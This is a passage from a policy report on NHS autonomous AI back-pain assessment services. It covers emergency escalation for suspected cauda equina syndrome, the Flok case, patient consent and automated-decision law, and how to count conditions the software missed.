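3. The clinician phones the hospital, explains the concern and sends a written summary. Someone at the hospital accepts the case and gives a name.
4. Two hours later, the clinician checks that she has arrived.
5. By the next morning, the clinician finds out what the hospital decided. The case stays open until then.

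The hospital's contact must be a person on duty with a phone that someone always answers. After the 2019 case, the spinal centre gave its surgeons a single "baton" phone that receives every referral alert, which they hand to the next doctor at each shift change.

GIRFT expects a referral to record the time of the assessment, the symptoms, how long they have lasted, how often they occur and whether they are getting worse. It also expects an examination of strength and feeling in the legs. An app cannot do this examination, so its summary should state that nobody has examined the patient. The patient needs her own copy of the summary to show at the desk. The first line should state what the hospital needs to do, for example "Possible cauda equina syndrome, numb between the legs since Thursday, please assess for emergency MRI", because a busy doctor may never reach page three of a list of answers.

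A GP practice can receive relevant information from a patient and still not use it. LBC's *Accessing GP services online could pose risk to patient safety, probe finds* describes a patient who noted a history of skin cancer on a practice's online form. Administrative staff triaged the form the next day, and the GP then made a non-urgent referral. The cancer was diagnosed late, and the patient needed complex surgery.

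The last step matters because a patient can reach a hospital without being assessed for the condition that the software suspected. The clinician should ask whether the hospital scanned the patient and, if it didn't, who decided against it and why. If the hospital rules out cauda equina syndrome, she still has severe back pain. Under Sussex MSK Partnership Central's *Integrated Triage Manual* (2020), written for a local NHS service, such patients get an urgent appointment with a clinician.

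### Telling, booking and calling

An app can tell the patient to go to A&E at no cost to the provider, but many patients do not go. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2013 and 2017 to hospital records. Of the callers whom NHS 111 told to go to A&E, 68.6% attended a major department within 48 hours. Some of the other 31% may have gone to a smaller unit or a hospital outside the region, but probably not all of them.

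Half of the callers who went arrived within an hour, and 94% within four hours. Of the callers who had not arrived after four hours, only about one in nine arrived later in the 48 hours. A provider that checks at two and four hours will therefore learn most of what it needs to know on the same day.

Booking an A&E time tells the hospital to expect the patient and lets staff see if they don't arrive. NHS England's *NHS Booking and Referral Standard* lets a service such as NHS 111 send a booking and the referral information to an A&E department's computer system. NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* indicators for 2023/24 set a standard of at least 70% for giving callers a booked A&E time. A company outside NHS 111 would have to connect to the same systems, and the contract should require it. A booked time suits a patient who needs care today, but someone with new saddle numbness should go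 to A&E at once, whatever slots are free.

The clinician should call the hospital for her. If the clinician has first phoned her and confirmed her symptoms, this call is the kind of telephone referral that GIRFT accepts. Hospital staff should recognise it, but they may not recognise a message on a patient's phone. If she is alone, cannot walk safely or has no transport, the clinician should call an ambulance too.

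Sending her to NHS 111 is a weaker handover than it looks, because a call handler starts triage again from the beginning and she might not speak to a clinician. The line answered calls in 54 seconds on average, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), but clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls that year.

### Nights, weekends and unanswered calls

An app can accept patients at 2am on a Sunday, but each receiving service has its own hours. Keeping one clinician on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time posts, which is a lot for a single area that may have a few emergencies a week. A provider working in several areas can share the cover between them, or it can pay an out-of-hours service to take the alerts. If it can do neither, it should not start new assessments when nobody is on duty to act on them, and should tell patients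 to call NHS 111 instead.

HSSIB found that many local hospitals could not use their MRI scanners out of hours because they lacked trained staff. *The cauda equina pathway*, published by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper three years after GIRFT set its four-hour target, describes the same problem at many district hospitals. The firm has an interest in cases of delayed treatment, but its claim fits HSSIB's earlier finding.

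The nearest hospital may therefore be the wrong one at night. The app needs a list of each scanner's operating hours, and the NHS trust has to keep it up to date. Before launch, somebody should ring every number on the list at 9pm on a Saturday.

When a patient with a red flag does not answer the phone, the task must pass to someone else before the shift ends. Under the Sussex manual, a clinician who can't reach the patient notifies the next colleague due to do triage that day. If that fails, or nobody else is due, the patient goes into an urgent telephone slot. A stricter rule seems right for a suspected emergency in an autonomous service. The clinician could call three times in an hour, text the advice, ring the emergency contact, and then ask the ambulance service or police to check on the patient. The app should collect the emergency contact's number and confirm the patient's address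 before asking about symptoms.

### The case of Amie Smith

Amie Smith's case went wrong when a hospital took over from the software. According to The Independent's *AI physiotherapist saves woman from paralysis after diagnosing rare medical condition* (2026), Smith, a 47-year-old carer, developed severe back pain in April 2025. It worsened quickly and spread to her legs, and she got an urgent GP appointment. The GP attributed the pain to fibromyalgia, a long-term condition that causes widespread pain, and she was referred to Flok. The local NHS trust in Cambridgeshire was trialling Flok's clinic.

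Smith completed the AI assessment on a Friday, and the software advised her to go to A&E. She went, and the hospital gave her muscle relaxants and sent her home, where she spent the weekend. On Monday, Kirsty Henderson, a Flok physiotherapist who had reviewed the assessment, phoned her and suspected cauda equina syndrome. Smith went back to hospital and had a scan, then surgery.

The software got the most important decision right. It asked the red-flag questions even though the patient's GP had already settled on another explanation, and it sent her to hospital instead of giving her exercises. Her pain in both legs would have put her outside Flok's limits anyway, but a rejection alone would not have told her that she needed A&E that day.

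The escalation failed at the hospital. If the A&E doctor received nothing from Flok, the doctor had only what a woman in severe pain thought to mention, and perhaps a misleadingly normal examination. A call from a clinician on Friday, naming the condition and asking for a scan, would have made it harder to send her home with muscle relaxants. The hospital might still have done so, since the consultant in the 2019 case knew about the suspected incontinence but booked a scan for later in the week.

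Henderson read the same answers the software had assessed, spoke to Smith and named the condition she suspected, so the second hospital visit could start from that suspicion. Her review came about three days after the software's advice, while GIRFT's limit for the scan is four hours. If she had read the assessment on Friday evening, she could have phoned while Smith was still in A&E.

Commissioners should ask why she read it. Flok's clinicians may review every emergency escalation, in which case the safeguard worked but slowly, or the case may have been in a sample and she read it by chance. Either way, commissioners should check that the same review still happens under Flok's new certificate.

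One publicised success is very weak evidence about how many cases the software misses. The Cambridgeshire trial treated more than 2,500 people, according to TrendWatching's *Flok's AI physiotherapy delivers on promise to drastically reduce wait times*. The BMJ Best Practice range for primary care implies one or two cases of cauda equina syndrome among them, and its higher secondary care rate implies about seven. If there were four, software that caught only 25% of cases would still have a 68% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.75⁴), which the company could then publicise.

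Missed patients rarely produce stories, because neither they nor the hospital may connect the emergency with the app.

### A model escalation table

HSSIB found that hospitals used "urgent" and "emergency" interchangeably, which left staff unsure when a scan would happen. An escalation table should therefore give each level a time limit in hours or days. ARMA, an alliance of musculoskeletal organisations, lists which conditions need same-day action and which need an urgent referral in its guidance *Urgent and Emergency Musculoskeletal Conditions Requiring Onward Referral* (2020). The levels below follow ARMA and GIRFT. The two-week limit for leg pain that has newly spread to both sides is GIRFT's, and the other time limits are suggestions.

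| Level and typical reason | Receiving service | Time limit | Confirmation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate: collapse, severe breathlessness, or an emergency below in someone who cannot travel safely | Ambulance service | Call now | Clinician stays on the phone until the crew arrives |
| Emergency: suspected cauda equina syndrome, cancer pressing on the spinal cord, or spinal infection | A&E at a hospital whose MRI scanner is running | Leave now, arrive within 2 hours | Hospital accepts by phone; clinician checks arrival, then the scan result or the reason for not scanning |
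| Same day: conflicting or missing red-flag answers | Provider's duty clinician | Call within 2 hours | Clinician records a decision; an unanswered call passes to the next clinician |
| Urgent: suspected fracture, or suspected cancer without signs of spinal cord pressure | GP or hospital specialist, by the agreed local route | Clinician contact within 1 working day | Provider sees an appointment date in the record and checks attendance |
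| Urgent: sudden sciatica in both legs without cauda equina symptoms | Musculoskeletal triage service | Seen within 2 weeks | The same, plus the cauda equina questions every few days until the appointment |
| Routine: no improvement, a problem outside the intended use, or a preference for a person | Local physiotherapy service | Local waiting time, counted from the original referral | Service accepts; patient gets a date |

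A patient can move to a more urgent level if their condition worsens. ARMA recommends the emergency pathway for someone with suspected cancer who becomes generally unwell, for instance with a fever. ARMA lists worsening weakness in one leg as urgent, while GIRFT's pathway treats severe weakness in both legs as an emergency.

Everyone in the table's second column also needs to agree to it. NHS England's specification for community musculoskeletal services excludes patients whose red flags need urgent or emergency hospital referral, so a provider that sends such patients to these services by default will probably get them back a few days later.

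### Whether hospitals and GPs can absorb the referrals

A commissioner can make a rough estimate before launch. The Cambridgeshire trial treated about 208 people a week. If the software sent 5% of them elsewhere, as in the Lothian staff pilot, that would be about ten a week. Suppose two of those ten went to the same hospital with suspected cauda equina syndrome.

Two more patients a week would add little to an A&E waiting room, but scanner capacity is a tighter limit. In a study reported by GIRFT, the Northern Care Alliance, an NHS trust, did 159 emergency scans for the syndrome in six months. That is about six a week, so two more would be an increase of a third. Even after the trust adopted the national pathway, only 62% of patients had the scan on the day they arrived, up from 53%. Only 4% of the scans, or one in 25, found the syndrome.

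Some weeks will also be much busier than average. If two patients arrive a week on average, chance alone will bring four or more in about one week in seven. Moving patients off a waiting list makes the peak worse because the software assesses everybody at once, so referrals that a physiotherapy department would have made over 18 weeks can all arrive in the first few.

GIRFT counts about 8,000 suspected cases a year nationally. If an app had 100,000 users a year and sent 1% of them to hospital as suspected cases, it would add up to 1,000, or an eighth more. Some of these patients would have gone to hospital anyway, and the service is meant to find the others earlier, but hospitals would need staff for the extra scans.

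GP practices need a similar check, at the hour when patients will call. A practice that gives out all its appointments at 8am cannot see a patient whom the app refers at 3pm. In the NHS 111 records, 15.1% of callers told to contact primary care within an hour went to A&E within two days, compared with 3.4% of those told to do so within 24 hours. The first group was probably sicker, so the gap does not measure how many failed to get an appointment, but A&E is the obvious place for patients who cannot get one.

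The commissioner should ask each service how many extra patients it can see on a Friday afternoon and a Sunday night, and compare the answers with demand in a busy week. After launch, it should measure waits from the software's flag, because a service could make its waits look shorter by starting the clock later. *Improving the suspected cauda equina syndrome pathway at a district general hospital* reports that staff at Medway Hospital met the target of a scan within four hours of the request, but patients still waited a median of 5.9 hours from arrival. If a hospital cannot cope, the provider can slow the intake of new patients or arrange for another hospital to take them. Making the software less cautious would also shorten the queue, but it would miss some emergencies.

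### Safety-netting for everyone else

Most patients are never escalated, and some of them will develop a serious condition after the software has accepted them. Safety-netting means telling patients which changes should make them seek help again, how soon and where. HSSIB adds that the clinician should explain the uncertainty and the plan in a way the patient understands. Its investigators found that leaflets about cauda equina syndrome varied in detail and language.

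A usable message is short and gives an action, for example: "Go to A&E now if you feel numb between your legs or when you wipe, if you have new trouble passing or holding urine, or if both legs become weak. Do not wait for your next session. Show this message at the desk." Showing the message means the patient doesn't have to describe the symptoms aloud at reception. ARMA recommends cards for the same reason. A second message should cover slower changes, such as fever, weight loss or pain that keeps getting worse, and give a date by which she should be better and a number to call if she isn't.

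The app should give this advice at every session and send it by text or letter, because a patient may have deleted the app by the time she needs it. Patients who leave the main route should get the advice too. GIRFT wants the card and video given to people waiting for an urgent appointment, and to those whose scan shows a trapped nerve but no cauda equina compression, since the syndrome can still develop.

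Reassurance can weaken safety-netting advice. A patient who has just read that her back pain is nothing serious may discount a new symptom later, so the software should tell her that it found no warning signs today and that this could change. Among NHS 111 callers told to look after themselves or see a GP, 10.5% went to A&E within 48 hours, and hospitals admitted 37% of that group. Some had probably got worse since the call, which is what safety-netting is meant for.

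Repeat contact is also a warning sign. NHS 111 referrals flag anyone who has called several times in a short period, a practice that PRSB's *111 Referral final report* traces to a coroner's ruling in the case of Penny Campbell. An AI service should also flag repeat contacts, and send any patient who starts a second assessment within a few days to a clinician, even if their answers still fall within the limits.

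Patients who stop using the app need a message with the red-flag questions, and a phone call if they had any feature that put them at higher risk. To check whether the advice works, the provider can phone 50 patients one week after their first session and ask what they would do if they went numb between the legs on a Saturday night. If ten would wait until Monday, the wording needs to change.

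## Asking patients for consent and keeping a human route open

When a patient taps "I agree" at the start of an AI-delivered assessment, she may be consenting to care, accepting that the service will use her health data, letting software make a decision about her, and joining a research study. UK law has separate rules for each, and the consequences of refusing differ.

| Question | Where the rule comes from | If she refuses |
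|---|---|---|
| Does she agree to the assessment and treatment? | *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and professional regulators' guidance | A person assesses her instead |
| May the service use her health data to treat her? | Data protection law and the duty of confidentiality, usually without asking for consent | The provider must still keep a record of the care it gave |
| May software alone make a significant decision about her? | Data protection law as changed by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person makes the decision |
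| Will she take part in research? | Research ethics rules | Her care goes on as before |

### Consent to care

Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention the risk, and her son was born with severe disabilities. In her case, the UK Supreme Court decided that clinicians must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the clinician knows, or should know, that this patient would.

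A standard consent screen can cover what a reasonable person would want to know, but it can't easily cover what matters to a particular patient. A man whose mother had spinal cancer that a doctor first took for a strain would care a great deal about the chance of a missed tumour. A physiotherapist might learn this in conversation, but an app shows him the same text as everyone else. Letting patients put questions to a person is therefore part of getting consent, as well as a safety feature.

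The court also warned that doctors do not meet this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or by getting a signature. Long terms and conditions would have the same weakness. In 2023 the Supreme Court added that clinicians use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable. For ordinary back pain, seeing a physiotherapist would very likely be one.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, treats consent as a conversation, and the Health and Care Professions Council requires physiotherapists to obtain it. These rules bind registered professionals, but in an autonomous clinic none of them has that conversation with the patient. The provider should name a clinician to approve the consent wording and be available to answer patients' questions.

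Asking for consent once, at the start, is not enough. A patient who agrees to answer questions has not agreed to six weeks of exercises, because she doesn't yet know what the software will recommend. Once it recommends the exercises, she needs a second, shorter explanation of what they involve, what might make her worse and what else she could do.

### Health data and research

Most health services do not rely on consent to use a patient's data for her own care. Under the UK GDPR, an NHS body normally relies on its public task and a provision that allows the use of health data for care. The separate duty of confidentiality lets staff share what they need for her treatment because she would expect them to. She needs a clear privacy notice. Asking her to "consent to data processing" would mislead her, because the provider has to keep its records even if she changes her mind.

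Other uses of her answers need their own justification. If the manufacturer wants to use them to develop a product for hip pain, the provider should ask her separately, because she may not expect that. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held workshops for the National Commission with 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. According to the UK government's summary of the Commission's research, the young people were concerned about undisclosed AI and private companies, and the carers about third parties getting access to data.

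Consent to research has to be separate from consent to care because a patient must be able to refuse research and still receive care. It is often unclear whether an AI service counts as research, and the Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), which oversees health research in England, told the Commission that organisations need more clarity about this. A provider that looks at its own results to improve its service is usually doing a service evaluation, which does not need approval from a research ethics committee. If it randomly assigns patients to the app or a physiotherapist, it is doing research.

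NICE lists Flok's clinic for use in research, but press reports describe an ordinary service. A commissioner should ask which it is. If it is research, patients need an information sheet, the project needs ethics approval, and patients who decline to take part need another route to care.

### Decisions made by software alone

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's rules on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which came into force in February 2026. They apply to significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect, that are made without meaningful human involvement. European regulators cite an effect on access to health services as an example. Accepting, turning away or discharging a patient is probably a significant decision, but an app's choice between two exercise clips probably isn't.

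For most personal data, the Act made automated decisions easier. It did much less for health data. Software can make a significant decision using health data only if one of two conditions applies:

- the patient has given explicit consent to the use of the data on which the decision is based; or
- the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or the law requires or authorises it, and there is also a substantial public interest.

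NHS patients generally have no contract for their care. An NHS body might argue that its legal powers authorise the software's decision and that the public interest is substantial, but a commissioner would need legal advice before relying on that argument. Explicit consent looks like the simplest route for an autonomous clinic. The provider may therefore need consent to let software make decisions from a patient's answers, even though it may not need consent to hold them.

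The provider must also tell the patient about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and give her a way to have a person intervene. If the software turns her away, she needs that intervention within days at most, so the provider should set a time limit for it.

Only meaningful human review takes a service outside these rules. According to long-standing guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, the reviewer must consider the decision and be able to change it. A reviewer who approves a long transcript in 15 seconds would struggle to meet that standard. Reviewing the advice after the patient receives it doesn't help, because they already have the decision. The ICO has been revising its guidance to match the 2025 Act, so a provider should check the current version before launch.

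### Telling patients that no person is there

The EU AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed, and from December 2027 organisations that use AI for a listed high-risk purpose, such as emergency triage, will also have to tell people when it helps make decisions about them.

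The UK has no general law of this kind, though data protection law requires providers to tell people about significant automated decisions. The National Commission has recommended going further. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care. The MHRA's wording is weaker, describing a "new expectation to be informed" and a proportionate approach to meeting it. According to Burges Salmon, the government has made transparency one of its ten priorities for the next year. The government plans to publish a draft implementation plan by the end of 2026, according to the Portuguese-language news report *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

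HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability post market surveillance innovation* (2026) reports that patients and members of the public who answered the Commission's call for evidence wanted consistent involvement, consent and clarity, while professionals wanted explanations in proportion to how the AI is used. The professionals' approach makes sense for minor tools, because a patient gains little from a notice about software that sorts a clinic's post, and twenty such notices would lead her to ignore the one that matters. If software alone decides whether she needs a doctor, a proportionate approach would be to tell her prominently before the assessment starts.

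Flok's rule-based engine may not count as AI under the EU's AI Act, so a lawyer could argue that the EU duty doesn't apply. Patients still need to know that nobody is listening, and they could easily think otherwise because the app's sessions look like live video calls. "The person on the video is a recording" would make this clearer than "You will be assessed by AI".

Eastern Eye describes a University of Edinburgh study in which patients could be less likely to disclose sensitive information, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew that AI was processing the consultation. Injected drug use is a red flag for spinal infection, so in a back-pain service a withheld answer could hide an emergency. The service can reduce this risk by explaining, next to the sensitive question, why it is asking and who will be able to read the answer. Hiding the AI would be worse, because it would deceive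 patients and many would find out anyway.

### What patients say they want

In a US national survey that Platt (2026) presented, 95.2% of people wanted health services to notify them when AI is used in their care. Almost anyone will say yes to more information when it has no downside for them, so the 62.7% who called notification very important are probably a better guide. Digital Health Insights reports that patients in US interviews wanted to hear about new tools before the appointment, so they had time to think of questions. A provider can do this by putting the explanation in the invitation as well as on the first screen.

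In the UK, Ipsos surveyed 2,214 adults in December 2025 for the Health Foundation, a health charity that was the Commission's research partner. People accepted AI most readily for administrative work. According to the UK government's summary, the least acceptable uses were triage and deciding who should be seen first. Support for every use fell when people were asked about AI without human oversight. The findings on triage and oversight both apply to AI-delivered same-day assessment when no clinician oversees it.

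If removing the human changes so many people's minds, a provider would find it hard to argue under *Montgomery* that a reasonable patient would attach no significance to it. A court would not decide the point by opinion poll, but the safe course is to treat the absence of a clinician as material and tell every patient.

*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) sets out five principles, drawing on extended discussions with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. According to the MHRA, these include accuracy as the public's top priority, human oversight as a critical condition for using AI, and no worse care for any group. Participants in the National Voices workshops, who considered an AI triage and booking system among other examples, wanted plain language, a person to speak to and a way to opt out. The six people with a learning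 disability wanted clear limits on high-stakes decisions and much stronger proof of safety.

A Health Foundation survey of 8,000 people in 2025 found that 16- to 24-year-olds, women and people on lower or less secure incomes tended to be less supportive of AI and more worried about safety and quality. Even so, 55% of the public thought health technology improved the quality of care, according to the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026).

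These results are limited because most respondents were imagining the service. The Health Foundation screened 503 papers on UK attitudes for the Commission and included 32, most of which explored hypothetical uses. It found that the public currently puts safeguards ahead of speed or availability, as quoted in Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*. Someone who has been unable to sleep for three weeks and faces an 18-week wait may rank these differently. A service that offers both routes, with accurate waiting times, would learn more from what its patients choose.

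### The Marburg pilot

In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, Russ, Mross and colleagues (2025) tested such a platform with patients in the emergency department at Marburg University Hospital in Germany in April 2025. Staff first triaged walk-in patients as usual, and the researchers invited only adults in the two least urgent groups. They excluded people whose German was not good enough or who had acute cognitive impairment. Of the 25 patients they approached, 20 agreed to take part.

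Each patient sat in a cabin, where a member of staff connected sensors for pulse, breathing, temperature and oxygen. An animated figure on a screen asked safety questions and then let the patient describe the problem. The system combined Ada, a commercial symptom checker, with a language model that ran on the hospital's own equipment. It produced an urgency rating, a suspected diagnosis and a report, which staff could edit. The session took 10.6 minutes on average, compared with about four for ordinary triage by staff. Patients then filled in questionnaires and received normal care.

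| What patients rated | Result |
|---|---|
| Ease of use (System Usability Scale, 0 to 100; above 80.3 counts as excellent) | 90.6 |
| The developers' intentions (1 to 5) | 4.40 |
| How understandable and predictable the system was (1 to 5) | 4.12 |
| General trust in it (1 to 5) | 3.92 |
| Its reliability and competence (1 to 5) | 3.62 |
| Felt that it answered their questions and included them in decisions | 13 of 20 |
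| Agreed that the information they received was of high quality | 12 of 20 |

Every patient strongly agreed that the system was easy to use, yet about a third did not feel informed or included. This is the most useful finding for consent, because a patient can get through an easy app without understanding what it has decided or why. Patients asked for clearer explanations of the suspected diagnosis and a summary at the end. The researchers noted that these additions would lengthen the session and suggested leaving some of them to staff, which an autonomous service cannot do.

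Patients were more confident that the developers meant well than that the system was competent, and they had little basis for judging competence because the study did not measure whether the diagnoses were right. They also knew that a nurse had already triaged them and that a doctor would see them afterwards. Their trust scores are therefore weak evidence of how patients would feel if the software made the final decision.

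The sample is also small. If 12 of 20 patients liked the information, the true share among similar patients could be from about 36% to 81%. The people who took part were probably more open to technology than the five who declined, yet two of the 20 would not recommend the system. One author founded Ada Health, although the paper reports that the company had no part in the study. Five of 25 people declined, so a service could reasonably plan for one patient in five refusing, but the true rate could also be one in 15 or two in five.

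### A model consent screen

The screen below is for an autonomous back-pain service. Each service would replace the invented details in square brackets with its own.

> If you have new numbness between your legs or new trouble peeing, stop here and go to A&E now.
>
> A computer program (AI) can assess your back pain today. The person on the video is a recording.
>
> The program decides what happens next. No doctor or physiotherapist will check its decision before you get it.
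>
> It cannot examine you, and it can miss a serious problem. It only covers lower back pain.
>
> You can ask for a person at any time. Tap "Talk to a person" or phone [number]. We will call you within [2 hours], from [8am to 8pm].
>
> If you don't want to use the program, a physiotherapist can phone you within [3 working days]. The wait to see one in person is about [11 weeks]. You keep your place in that queue whatever you choose.
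>
> Buttons: "Yes, let the program decide my next step" / "I want a person" / "I have a question"

The emergency advice comes first because someone with emergency symptoms should not spend time on a consent screen. The first button is a full sentence so that a patient who taps it makes an explicit statement about the automated decision. The provider should record the time, the choice and the version of the wording. The waiting times have to be current so that patients don't choose the program based on false information.

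Some managers will object that "it can miss a serious problem" frightens people, given that physiotherapists miss things too. The provider could fairly include that comparison if it had reliable figures for both, but reassurance without figures would be marketing. The consent text deliberately leaves out research, marketing and product development, which need their own screens with no boxes ticked in advance. If clinicians review every decision first, the provider should change the third line to reflect this and include the usual delay.

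A provider can check whether the screen works by adding one question after it: "Who decides what happens next?" A patient who answers "a physiotherapist" has not understood the main point. The software should explain again and, if she gets it wrong a second time, offer her a call.

### Trying the screen on hard cases

Patients do use AI assessment services while in severe pain, as Amie Smith did with Flok's. Someone in that state will tap whatever looks fastest, and the official code of practice on mental capacity in England and Wales lists severe pain among the things that can temporarily affect a person's ability to decide. Better wording won't solve this, but the app could first ask whether the pain makes it hard to read or concentrate, and offer a clinician's call within two hours to anyone who answers yes.

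For patients who speak little English, the consent screen and every question need to be in their own language, and clinicians who speak it should check the red-flag wording. Translating only the consent screen would make matters worse, because a patient would agree in Polish and then face questions about numbness in English. If the whole assessment isn't translated, the first page should offer a list of languages and lead to a call with a professional interpreter. A relative is a poor substitute, since a woman may not want to discuss her bladder or her sex life through her son. Where an app works only in English, as Flok's does, these patients depend entirely on the interpreter route, and the contract should state its waiting time.

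Flok accepts only adults, but the NHS App is open from the age of 13, so a triage tool inside it needs a rule for users under 18. In England and Wales, people aged 16 and 17 can consent to treatment themselves. Younger people can consent if a clinician judges that they understand enough about the particular decision (Gillick competence). Scottish law is broadly similar. An app can't make that judgement, so it should refer a 14-year-old who describes back pain to a clinician. It should not automatically alert a parent, because that could deter a teenager who has something private to disclose.

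Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, everyone aged 16 or over is presumed to have the capacity to decide unless shown otherwise. A person has capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice, with help if needed. Someone with early dementia may be able to do this at some times and not others. The software can detect a few signs that a patient may lack capacity, such as wrong answers to the question about who decides or contradictions between pages, and should then arrange a call.

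A relative will often be holding the phone, so the app should ask whether the user is answering for someone else. A daughter can consent for her father only if he lacks capacity and she holds a power of attorney that covers health. If he lacks capacity and she doesn't hold one, a clinician has to decide what is in his best interests. The researchers in Marburg avoided these problems by excluding people with acute cognitive impairment or too little German. A small pilot can do that, but a public service can't leave them without care.

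### Does a long wait make consent less free?

The remaining hard case is also the most common. A patient would prefer to be assessed by a person but would have to wait months, while the software is available today. The information on the screen is accurate, but it may leave her feeling that she has no choice.

Her consent is arguably less than free because the NHS controls her options. It runs the app and decides how many physiotherapists to employ, so it has created the pressure to use the software, and it saves money when she gives in. Long NHS waits already push some people towards AI outside the NHS. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 25% gave long waits for NHS services as a reason, according to King's Health Partners (2026), a partnership of London hospitals and a university. Pennell (2026), in *AI- CA Views*, reports a similar finding from the patient body Healthwatch,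 which includes physiotherapy delays among the reasons. Under data protection law, explicit consent must be freely given, and the ICO warns public bodies that people may feel they cannot refuse them.

People often make valid choices in bad circumstances. A patient with appendicitis can validly consent to surgery even though the alternative may be death. Philosophers who write about coercion usually distinguish threats from offers by asking whether refusing leaves a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the wait was 18 weeks before the app arrived and is still 18 weeks for patients who decline it, the app has added an option without making those patients worse off. Withdrawing it to protect patients' freedom would leave them with only the 18-week wait.

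The reply is convincing if its starting point is right, but the two sides disagree about that. Critics can say that she was entitled to timely care all along, so the NHS is offering a substitute for something it already owed her. The legal support for this is thin, because the 18-week right in the NHS Constitution for England covers consultant-led treatment, which community physiotherapy usually is not. A more practical worry is that refusing the app could leave patients worse off than they were before it was introduced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,800 people are waiting and physiotherapists see 90 a week, so the wait is 20 weeks. Half of the patients then move to the app.

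| Physiotherapy appointments a week after the move | Wait for the 900 who stay |
|---|---|
| 90 (no cuts) | 10 weeks |
| 45 (half) | 20 weeks |
| 30 (a third) | 30 weeks |

In the first row, the app helps even the people who refuse it. In the last row, they wait ten weeks longer than if the app had never been launched, so they are penalised for refusing. Many of the 900 will not have had a choice, because the software could not accept them, for example if they had pain in both legs, spoke little English or had no smartphone. The cut would affect them too.

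Consent can be free enough despite a long wait, under conditions that a commissioner can write into the contract. A patient who declines the app must keep her place in the queue, and the app must not lengthen the wait for a human assessment. She should also be able to try the app and change her mind without starting again.

A fast human assessment goes further. The patient most urgently needs somebody to check that nothing serious is wrong, and a phone call is enough for that. If 1,000 people a week use the service and 10% ask for a person, ten-minute calls would take about 17 clinician hours a week, or 33 hours if 20% ask. She might still wait months for hands-on treatment, but her choice of who first assesses her would no longer depend on how long she can bear to wait. Offering the fast assessment would also make it easier for the provider to show that her explicit consent was freely given.

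### Keeping the human route real

Ministers have promised that traditional routes will remain. In LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the health secretary, James Murray, argued that people who are happy to use the NHS App's triage tool will free staff to help those who would rather call and see a GP "straight away". He compared it to the tax office, where he said digital services had freed staff for people who were vulnerable or confused. This argument, which is the first row of the table above, holds only if practices keep the staff time that the tool frees. The promise also sets no numerical target, but a commissioner could add one, for instance that anyone who phones gets an answer within ten minutes and a decision from a person the same day.

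Keeping a phone line open does not guarantee that a person makes the decision. If a patient rings because she does not want the AI, and the receptionist types her answers into the same tool and reads out the result, the software has still made the decision. The contract should define the human route as one in which a trained person decides. Practices should also record her preference, so that she doesn't have to argue for it every time she calls.

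Some people cannot use an app. Many of them have no smartphone, and others own one but may be unable to answer the questions because of poor sight or shaking hands. Participants in the National Voices workshops regarded exclusion as a risk to patient safety, and the unpaid carers among them warned of a two-tier system. The usual response is to offer help with the technology, for example in a library. This works better for ordering a repeat prescription than for an assessment, where a patient may have to answer questions about incontinence in front of a volunteer.

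A room in a clinic would be better, and the Marburg cabin suggests that this can work. Staff set up the equipment, and the patients, the oldest of whom was 86, spoke their answers. Most had little or no experience of similar systems, and none reported difficulty using this one. But the researchers did not measure digital skills, and people who feared the technology could have declined to take part.

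To check whether patients can actually reach a person, a commissioner can ask for monthly figures, broken down by age group, language, disability and neighbourhood, on how many people the service offered the app, how many finished the assessment, how many asked for a person, and how long those people waited. If over-70s make up 20% of referrals but 5% of the app's users, a fall in the average wait could hide that older patients are waiting as long as ever, so their wait should be reported separately. Somebody should also ring the human line at 8am on a Monday, ask for a physiotherapist instead of the app, and write down what happens.

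## Judging whether the assessments are safe

An AI-delivered assessment can have the right certificates, attentive reviewers and a working escalation route, and still send home people who have cancer. To find out whether it does, researchers have to follow its patients through their later hospital and GP records, count the serious conditions it missed, and compare the result with that for similar patients in ordinary care. They have rarely done this for AI triage in general practice, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Flok.

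### Counting missed conditions

Suppose software accepts a 61-year-old man with back pain in March and gives him exercises, and in June a hospital finds cancer in his spine. This may or may not be a miss. He may have been losing weight in March and tapped "no" because he was pleased about it, or the tumour may have caused no recognisable sign until May. A useful count therefore needs several steps:

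1. The provider lists everyone who started an assessment, including those who gave up halfway and those the software sent elsewhere.
2. An NHS analyst links the list to hospital and GP records and finds every later diagnosis of fracture, infection, cancer or cauda equina syndrome. Three months is probably long enough for most of these, but a year is safer for cancer.
3. Two clinicians read each case without knowing which service the patient used. They judge whether the signs were there on the day of the assessment and whether a careful clinician would have acted on them.
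4. They record how long the diagnosis took and what the delay cost the patient, such as a bigger operation, lasting weakness or incontinence.

Calculating the software's sensitivity requires outcomes for the patients it sent elsewhere as well as those it accepted. For example, if five of the 20 people it sent to hospital had a serious condition, and three more serious cases were found among the people it accepted, its sensitivity was 5 out of 8.

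Patients with ordinary back pain can be harmed too, for instance if the exercises make them worse or they spend six weeks on a programme that doesn't help. So the follow-up should also measure pain, function and quality of life, and count how many patients saw a GP or physiotherapist anyway.

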